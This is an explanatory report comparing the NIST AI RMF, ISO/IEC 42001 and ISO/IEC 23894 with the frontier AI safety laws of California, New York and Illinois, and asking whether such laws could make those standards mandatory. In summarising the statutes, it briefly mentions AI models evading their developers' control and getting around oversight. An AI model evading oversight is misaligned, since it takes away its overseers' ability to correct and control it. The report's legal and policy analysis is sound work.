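# Whether frontier AI safety law can require a standards framework such as NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001

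## What would it mean for a law to require a standard?

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, with the aim of preventing rare but very large harms. In the United States, California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three order the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, but none orders them to follow a published risk-management standard. The best-known such standards for AI are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. A legislature could try to make one of them compulsory. The effect would depend on what the standard contains and on what "require" means, because a statute can bring in a standard in several quite different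 ways.

The three laws are "substantially harmonized", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can adapt to many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. New York's final text adopted the same criteria, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

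Frontier AI safety laws address "catastrophic risk", which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a biased hiring tool, regardless of how many people it harms.

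### Standards, laws and the word "shall"

NIST is a federal agency that publishes measurements and technical guidance. It also houses the centre that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The centre was long known as CAISI and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Committees of experts draft their standards, and joint standards carry both names.

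ISO/IEC's drafting rules, the *Directives, Part 2* (2021), define a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Following a standard is voluntary by default, but legislation or a contract can make it mandatory by referring to the standard. ISO's guide for drafters states that "ISO standards are not law" and forbids clauses that demand compliance with the law.

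In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, from which an organisation may not deviate if it wants to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable but that users may decline. The German occupational safety and standards commission, in KANBrief (2015), urges committees to choose such verbs carefully, since a careless choice leaves users unsure what binds them. Under the drafting rules, requirements must also be objectively verifiable, so drafters may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which no inspector could check.

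The NIST AI RMF is voluntary guidance without certification (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO's general risk-management standard to AI, is also guidance. A statute that told developers to "comply with" a guidance standard would be ordering them to comply with recommendations. A legislature could add that every "should" counts as a "shall", but the standard's drafters never had to word those sentences so that an inspector could test them.

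ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, and accredited bodies certify organisations against it, but the requirements apply to the organisation rather than its products. The drafting rules use a table to illustrate two kinds of product requirement. "The table shall have four wooden legs" prescribes a design, while a rule that the table must pass set tests of stability and strength prescribes performance. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would instead require the furniture maker to adopt a policy on table safety, put someone in charge of it, study how tables fail, keep records and review all of this at intervals. According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes, not the release of a particular system. A certificate is therefore evidence about how a developer runs its AI work, and only indirectly about whether its newest model is dangerous.

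ISO standards also cannot require assessment by an independent body. Under what ISO calls the neutrality principle, they must leave it possible for the user or a customer to do the assessment. A law that only required compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore let developers assess their own compliance. A legislature that wants independent audits has to require them in the statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does this for that state's own protocol duty, requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

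### Five ways a law can treat a standard

The sample clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from any statute.

| Treatment | Sample clause | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Order compliance | "A large frontier developer shall comply with ISO/IEC 42001:2023." | Meet every requirement in the standard |
| Reward compliance (safe harbour) | "A court shall presume that a developer conforming to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 took reasonable care." | Nothing, but conformity brings a legal advantage |
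| Order a description | "A developer shall publish a protocol describing how it incorporates national and international standards." | Explain its approach in public |
| Order consideration | "A developer shall take the NIST AI RMF into account when it writes its protocol." | Weigh the text, with freedom to depart from it |
| Leave standards out | "A developer shall write, publish and follow a safety protocol." | Whatever the rest of the statute demands |

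A law that orders developers to comply with a standard makes the standard's text part of the law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Because the sample clause names a year, it adopts only that edition (static incorporation). If the clause omitted the year and covered future editions, each revision by the standards committee would change developers' legal duties without a new vote in the legislature (dynamic incorporation).

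California's law contains a small safe harbour, which covers incident reporting rather than risk-management standards. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting safety incidents are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated document counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it follows the document. After the declaration, failing to meet the federal document is itself a violation of California law, so even guidance that was voluntary when a federal agency wrote it can bind a developer that has opted in.

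California and Illinois require a developer to describe, in a protocol the statutes call a frontier AI framework, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause names no standard, so the developer chooses. What the developer writes can become binding, because the same section requires it to comply with its own framework. If a company wrote there that it will conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the state could hold it to that. But the company could later remove the commitment, provided that it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

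A duty to consider a standard can fall on the regulator instead of the firm. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". It must take into account similar thresholds in international standards, but it may recommend something else.

Even if a statute does not mention standards, a developer's customers can require them. A bank or a government department can make certification a condition of purchase, and the developer's duty then comes from the contract.

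### Technique, result or management

The choice between a standard and a protocol is mostly a choice within one kind of regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or steps a firm must use when it acts. Performance-based regulation prescribes a result at the output stage, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose the means. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to study its own risks and make rules for itself that serve a public goal.

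US food safety law combines planning requirements with performance standards. Meat and poultry processors must identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they can control each hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. The government also sets some performance standards, for E. coli and Salmonella.

In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, government can regulate the social result if it can measure that result at low cost, and it can prescribe the technique if firms are similar and their technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where government can do neither.

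*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that a fixed design rule or a uniform performance test will fit few AI tools, because the tools differ in design, training data and use, and they change quickly. It makes an exception for narrow products such as a car's AI-assisted braking system, which can undergo the same test as any other brake. General-purpose models are harder to test because their uses vary widely.

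Part of this argument is weaker for frontier safety law, because large frontier developers are few, their products are broadly similar, and the laws list a handful of harms instead of covering everything from cancer screening to film recommendations. A regulator could imagine a common test for, say, help with biological weapons. The part about change over time is stronger, since a technique that a legislature prescribed this year might be obsolete before the rule took effect. A regulator also can't measure the most important result, the absence of a catastrophe, from year to year. It can only measure proxies, such as how a model performs on tests of dangerous abilities.

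Both options in dispute are management-based. Coglianese and Lazer list the typical elements of a mandated plan as hazard identification, steps to reduce risk, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, staff training, and evaluation of the management system itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires most of these through a cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving. California's framework also requires many of them, through risk assessments, mitigations, incident response, internal governance and a yearly review. Coglianese and Lazer treat ISO 14001, the corresponding standard for environmental management, as a voluntary version of the same approach.

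Coglianese and Lazer's model of a firm's incentives explains why such a law has to require more than a document. Left alone, a firm will plan only if the payoff it expects, before planning, from carrying out the plan is greater than the cost of planning. It will then carry out the plan only if the actual payoff turns out to be positive. Coglianese and Lazer think both conditions probably fail in most regulated fields, so government must penalise both the failure to plan and the failure to follow through. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only the plan. California's requirement to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covers both stages.

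A firm that must obey its own plan has a reason to write an undemanding one. Coglianese and Lazer expect that if the regulator cannot judge the planning, firms will write plans that minimise their own costs rather than the public's. More detailed criteria help inspectors, but past some point they remove the flexibility that justified the approach. The Massachusetts rules required a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents, by contrast, lists eight matters that operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections.

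The dispute is over who decides what goes in the plan. If the law mandates ISO/IEC 42001, an international committee decides, and the standard's annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. If the law mandates a written protocol, the legislature supplies the headings, as California's did with ten. A law with no list would leave everything to the firm. But under any of these arrangements, the firm writes the most important parts. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, as Dhiman observes, and California asks developers to describe the danger thresholds they themselves use.

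### Lawful, workable, useful

Whether a law can require a standard is both a legal and a practical question, and a proposal may pass on one and fail on the other. The legal question is whether a legislature may give binding force to a text that a private committee wrote and may later revise, and whether a US state may do so in a field that the federal government wants to control. The practical question is whether the law would work with existing texts. An order to comply with the NIST AI RMF might survive every constitutional challenge and still give a court nothing definite to enforce.

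The last question is whether the requirement would make models safer. A legislature could lawfully require certification to ISO/IEC 42001, and auditors could carry it out, but every large developer might get its certificate without changing any decision about which models to release.

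## What do NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 ask a developer to do?

The NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 all have an organisation identify the risks of its AI systems, judge how serious they are, act on them and keep monitoring afterwards. They also let the organisation decide how much risk is too much. The NIST AI RMF appeared in January 2023, ISO/IEC 23894 in February and ISO/IEC 42001 in December, according to a timeline that Schlenoff presented in a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute.

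### The NIST AI RMF

Congress ordered the NIST AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In an accompanying roadmap, NIST describes the framework's goal as offering a "voluntary resource" to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework should suit organisations of every size and sector, whatever they use AI for. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a company that trains a frontier model therefore use the same text.

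The core of the NIST AI RMF is a list of 72 outcomes, by the count in Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls these outcomes subcategories and sorts them into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Govern concerns the whole organisation. Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI (Govern 2.3). The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6), has a procedure for retiring them safely (Govern 1.7), and makes it possible to test systems, identify incidents and share information about them (Govern 4.3).

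The Map function deals with one system at a time. The developer records what the system is for, who will use it and in what setting. Under Map 5.1, the developer also estimates the likelihood and size of each possible impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. NIST expects the developer to then know enough to make a first "go/no-go decision" on whether to build or deploy the system.

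The Measure function covers testing, which NIST recommends before deployment and regularly afterwards. The developer starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). Regular assessments involve outside reviewers or in-house experts who were not front-line developers of the system (Measure 1.3).

Under the Manage function, the developer ranks the risks it has found and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, and gives someone the responsibility and means to switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

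NIST words most of the subcategories as descriptions of a finished state, without "shall" or "should". Even those that look demanding can leave the standard to the developer. Measure 2.6, for instance, describes a system that the developer has shown to be safe, that can fail safely, and whose remaining risk does not exceed the "risk tolerance", which the organisation itself determines and documents under Map 1.5. A developer with a high tolerance could therefore achieve the outcome with a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back. Other subcategories would be hard to inspect. Govern 4.1 describes policies that foster a "safety-first mindset", and two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same laboratory had one.

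Users can also choose which parts to apply. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and that some organisations may select from the categories and subcategories while others apply them all. Once a governance structure exists, they may take the functions in any order. A separate Playbook suggests ways to achieve each outcome, and it is voluntary too. If a statute only ordered developers to "implement the NIST AI RMF", a company could apply ten subcategories and ignore the other 62, as NIST expressly allows. The statute would have to state which outcomes are compulsory and, for many of them, what counts as achieving them.

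### The Generative AI Profile

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and settings through profiles. The profile closest to frontier models is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST released in July 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

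| Risk area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data, and the identification of people in anonymous data |
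| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the computing that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or unwarranted aversion to it |
| Information integrity | Mass production of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns |
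| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse imagery and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable data or software from third parties, and poor vetting of suppliers |

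Most of the list concerns harms that an ordinary business could cause with a chatbot or an image generator. The entries on CBRN information and information security come closest to the weapons and cyberattacks in the state laws. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024, so it left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

The date matters especially for the CBRN entry. NIST cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, and it recommended continued monitoring because that could change. A developer that relies on this finding today is relying on tests of models more than two years old.

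After the risks, the profile lists suggested actions, more than two hundred by Dhiman's count, each under a subcategory of the main framework. The public working group that advised NIST on the profile concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where a text or image came from), and most of the actions fall under those headings. One action is to prepare a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. This is among the most relevant items for a frontier developer, and it again depends on what the developer considers unacceptable.

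### A framework under revision

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" as upcoming in slides for its advisory committee in March 2026. In mid-2026, a notice on the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, said that version 1.0 was under revision. NIST updated its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), at the end of September, and the page still listed the framework under its old name. Saxton's cross-reference was still to version 1.0 when he checked it on 10 November. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026.

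The deletions the Action Plan calls for would affect only a small part of the framework's core. Govern 3, on workforce diversity and inclusion, is the most obvious target, followed by the mention of demographic diversity in Map 1.2. Measure 2.12, an environmental subcategory, might also be deleted, although it does not mention climate change. The instruction does not address how a developer tests for dangerous abilities. NIST could go further, however, since its March slides describe the revised framework as one of several resources meant to advance the administration's priorities.

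NIST is adding to the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will guide operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, when they use AI. The profile is meant more for these operators than for the developers whose models they use.

A legislature that wanted to name the NIST AI RMF in a law in late 2026 would therefore have a poor choice of editions. Version 1.0 is complete and public, but NIST is replacing it. No legislator has been able to read the next version, which may be better or worse suited to a legal requirement.

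### ISO/IEC 42001

Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and ISO 9001, on quality. A company already certified to those standards will know most of the routine. The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10.

Under Clause 4, the developer identifies the outside pressures that affect its AI work, who has a stake in that work and what they need, and then sets the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign roles.

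Most of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 that matter for safety are in Clause 6, on planning. The developer must set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then have a repeatable process for finding risks, estimating their likelihood and consequences, and comparing them with the criteria. It chooses a treatment for the risks that don't meet the criteria, and a designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The clause also requires a process for assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to do this assessment.

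Clause 7 covers staff competence, awareness of the policy, communication and control of documents. Clause 8 requires the developer to carry out its plans and to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. Clause 10 requires the developer to correct failures, look for their causes and keep improving the system.

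Annex A adds the 38 controls under nine headings: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for outside parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control gives staff a way to report concerns. Others cover event logs and a plan for telling users about incidents. The control on verification and validation comes closest to a safety test. It requires the developer to define its test measures and specify when to use them, but does not list tests or set a pass mark.

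A developer first decides which controls its risks call for, then checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary. It records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, along with its reasons for including or excluding Annex A controls. It can exclude a control because its risk assessment found no need for it, which is sensible for a small firm that only buys AI tools and has no training data to manage. But a developer that is complacent in assessing its risks can also justify a short list of controls, and that list will be consistent with its risk assessment.

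Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company also chooses the scope of its management system. The scope may be the whole business, one division or one product. The company must take account of its circumstances and of interested parties when it makes this choice, but the standard does not require the scope to include the most dangerous activity.

The other annexes provide guidance and reference material. Dhiman describes Annex B as guidance on how to implement the controls, Annex C as a catalogue of sources of AI risk, and Annex D as advice for particular sectors. The sources in Annex C include model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time, and a lack of explainability.

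### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. ISO/IEC 23894 offers one, based on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It sets out principles, a way of building risk management into an organisation, and a process for handling individual risks. ISO/IEC 23894 follows that structure and adds advice specific to AI.

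Suppose a developer worries that customers will use its model to write malicious software. It would first define the product, its users and how much harm it is prepared to tolerate. It would then look for sources of the risk, such as training data full of working exploits or a feature that lets the model run code without supervision. Next it would estimate how likely the misuse is and how much damage would follow, and compare the result with the limit it had set. If the risk was too high, it could filter requests, vet its customers or drop the feature. Along the way it would consult the people affected and keep records, and it would revisit the assessment when conditions changed.

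Nearly all of that would look familiar to a safety manager in any industry. Most of the additions for AI are in the annexes. One annex lists objectives that an AI system can put at risk, including fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. Another lists sources of risk, such as a high level of automation, a lack of transparency and problems with machine-learning data. A third matches the steps of risk management to the stages of an AI system's life, from the first idea to retirement. These stages matter because a system can become riskier after release without any change to its code, for example when users discover a new way to prompt it.

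ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so no one can be certified to it. But if a developer writes its risk assessment method into their ISO/IEC 42001 procedures, an auditor will check whether the developer followed it.

### How certification works

ISO writes standards but does not certify companies. A developer that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body, usually a private company, to audit it. A national accreditation body can accredit the certification body. In the United States this is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board, and in Britain it is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Firms can sell certificates without accreditation, so a statute that required certification would need to specify accredited certification.

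The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents. They check that the scope makes sense, that the policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability exist, and that the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 they look for evidence that people do what the documents prescribe, by interviewing staff and tracing samples of records. A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. The company has to correct a major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but a credible plan to correct a minor one is usually enough. Someone who was not on the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate.

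Dhiman reports that the certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. These are smaller than the initial audit and sample only part of the system. A fuller audit follows before the certificate expires.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for certification bodies, whatever kind of management system they audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology and how long an audit should take. It came out more than a year after ISO/IEC 42001, so certificates issued in the meantime may rest on less expert audits.

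The developer chooses and pays the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this as a threat to impartiality and requires safeguards against it, but the certification body still loses income if the developer leaves.

### A certificate for one product

Fenwick AI, an invented company, sells access to its Fenwick 3 model through a commercial API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. A separate research division is training Fenwick 4. Customers have started to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so Fenwick applies for one with the scope "operation and support of the commercial API", which excludes the research division.

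The auditors would see evidence of this sort:

- the scope statement, and an AI policy that the chief executive has approved
- an inventory of the models behind the API, with the data and computing resources they depend on
- the risk criteria, the register of risks, and a record of who accepted each remaining risk
- impact assessments for users and for society
- the statement of applicability, which leaves out the controls on the use of AI systems because the scope covers only a service that Fenwick supplies to others
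- test reports and approvals for recent releases, event logs and incident tickets
- training records, internal audit reports and minutes of the management review

They might choose one update to Fenwick 3 and trace it from the risk assessment to the test report to the manager's approval. They would probably also ask how the API team receives new models from the research division, since the division is in effect a supplier. Say they find two impact assessments are overdue. Fenwick promises to complete them and gets its certificate in May.

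In August it releases Fenwick 4 through the API. The new model is far better than the old one at finding security flaws in software. This is a significant change, so clause 8 requires Fenwick to repeat its risk assessment. In the new assessment, Fenwick rates the danger of criminal misuse as moderate. Moderate risks are acceptable under its own criteria, so it goes ahead, and its certificate remains valid throughout.

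The auditors may not see the file until the following spring. They can then check whether the assessment took place before the release, whether competent people carried it out by the approved method, and whether the right manager accepted the remaining risk. If Fenwick had skipped the assessment, they would record a nonconformity, and the certification body could suspend the certificate if Fenwick failed to correct it. But if Fenwick did the assessment properly and accepted a risk that most outside experts would call reckless, the auditors would have little to object to. They could challenge a rating that contradicted Fenwick's own test results, but they could not replace Fenwick's risk limit with a stricter one.

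In August, then, the certificate is evidence that Fenwick had a working system for assessing changes to its API at the last audit, and that a model like Fenwick 4 should have gone through it. It does not show that Fenwick 4 is safe or that anyone outside the company has tested it. It also does not cover how well the research division protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or what employees did with the model inside the company before its release. A wider scope would give auditors access to the research division's records, which would be a real improvement, but Fenwick would still set the limit on acceptable risk.

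The gap between audits is a further weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, puts the doubling time for the length of task that agents can complete alone at roughly four months. At that pace, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the next annual audit. Auditors would also have little technical material to use in assessing them, since no consensus standards for AI agents existed in February 2026, according to Schlenoff's timeline.

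The certificate still has some value to a customer or an insurer, because a company that keeps an inventory, investigates its incidents and knows who approved each release is probably a safer choice than one that does not. Trout and colleagues accordingly advise insurers to consider which standards a client has been audited against, and to carry out or require performance evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The audit gives the insurer information about the company, and the tests give it information about the model.

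The NIST framework is free to read, whereas the ISO/IEC texts cost money, which creates a legal difficulty if a statute makes them binding. ISO's committees review each standard at least every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it.

| | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO/IEC 23894:2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | US federal agency | ISO and IEC, private international bodies | ISO and IEC, private international bodies |
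| Binding language | None; a list of outcomes to select from | "Shall" in clauses 4 to 10; Annex A controls open to justified exclusion | None; "should" throughout |
| Certifiable | No | Yes, typically for three years with annual surveillance | No |
| Price of access | Free | Paid copy from ISO or a national standards body | Paid copy from ISO or a national standards body |
| Revision cycle | Regular review without a fixed interval; revision in progress in late 2026 | Review at least every five years | Review at least every five years |

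## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

None of the three state laws requires a developer to adopt the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894. Outside standards come up under only one of the ten headings that a developer's written protocol must cover.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York passed its first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced the text. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report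 in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. That Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Its framework and penalty sections match those in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version still in circulation.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
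| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

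The framework is the main requirement of each law, but not the only one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The main penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that published no transparency report would break the law but not face a fine under those clauses.

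### The ten matters

The list comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. The framework must describe how the developer deals with:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework
2. setting and assessing the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
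3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering and theft
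8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The list specifies which subjects the developer must address but lets the developer decide the level of safety. The second item does not specify how dangerous a capability must be to cross a threshold, and the third does not specify how strong a mitigation must be. The fourth requires a review before release but does not forbid releasing a model that does badly in it.

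The list is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in one respect. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave the division that trains its next model out of scope, but a frontier AI framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and address internal use, even if only briefly.

### The clause on standards

None of the three laws defines "national standard", "international standard" or "industry-consensus best practice". ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 are international standards. The NIST AI RMF is harder to classify. Most readers would probably count it as a national standard, but NIST presents it as a voluntary resource. "Industry-consensus best practice" is the loosest of the three terms, because nobody is responsible for deciding when the industry agrees. The legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 give one example, stating that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice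 to write and publish frontier AI frameworks. Read literally, this means that a company follows at least one best practice just by producing the framework the law requires.

The clause also lets the developer decide which standards to discuss, because it does not refer to "all" standards or to "applicable" ones. The standards have to go into the framework, which the laws define as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. A certificate that covers a company's customer-service chatbot would have no obvious place there.

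The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, but only to describe how it approaches incorporating outside standards. The framework sections of all three laws mention neither NIST nor ISO. Summaries of the laws sometimes suggest a firmer requirement. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes the Illinois frameworks as documents that explain "the company's compliance with industry safety standards", which could be misread as requiring compliance with a standard such as the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

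New York's wording is more demanding than that of the other two states, which use "approach", a word that can mean a plan or an attitude. New York's "handles" suggests something the company already does, and "in detail" probably rules out a one-sentence answer. California's drafters had been making their bill less demanding. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote to thank SB 53's author for amendments that changed the level of detail required in the framework.

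A developer with customers across the country will probably write one framework to satisfy the strictest wording, so New York's verbs would matter most in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine expects a similar effect from the three laws together, which it calls a de facto national compliance standard.

New York can also require more without passing another statute, because an office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could plausibly require every developer to list the standards it considered and explain why it rejected any. Requiring compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 would be much harder to defend as a way of implementing a duty to describe.

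### How California retreated from mandatory guidance

California came close to requiring standards outright in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill went through ten rounds of amendment between March and August, according to the California Legislature's list. The amendments weakened its provisions on official guidance.

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined "covered guidance" to include applicable guidance from NIST and from a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, as well as applicable safety-enhancing standards from standards organisations and industry best practices. The last term could cover the testing procedures of developers with comparable models. This version required a developer to "implement all covered guidance" before training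 a model if it could not rule out that the model would have hazardous capabilities.

This would have turned NIST's voluntary guidance into law, and probably ISO/IEC 42001 too. The definition did not specify editions, so new guidance would have bound developers as it came out. Developers would have struggled to comply, because organizations apply the NIST AI RMF selectively and it is unclear what "all" would have meant for it. The reference to comparable developers might also have made one company's new test a legal duty for its competitors.

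By 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had narrowed the category. It no longer included standards organisations, and it covered NIST guidance only where relevant to managing the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. Developers still had to implement everything that remained in the category.

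The final version of the bill, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, only required a developer to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance. The guidance could come from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (the forerunner of CAISI), a state agency or "other reputable standard-setting organizations". A developer could have considered the NIST AI RMF, rejected it and still complied.

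The final bill would still have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. Each developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol" with protections that satisfied this duty of care, worded objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. No standard was binding, but in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models.

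Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the bill's references to official guidance, and his veto message cited the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted.

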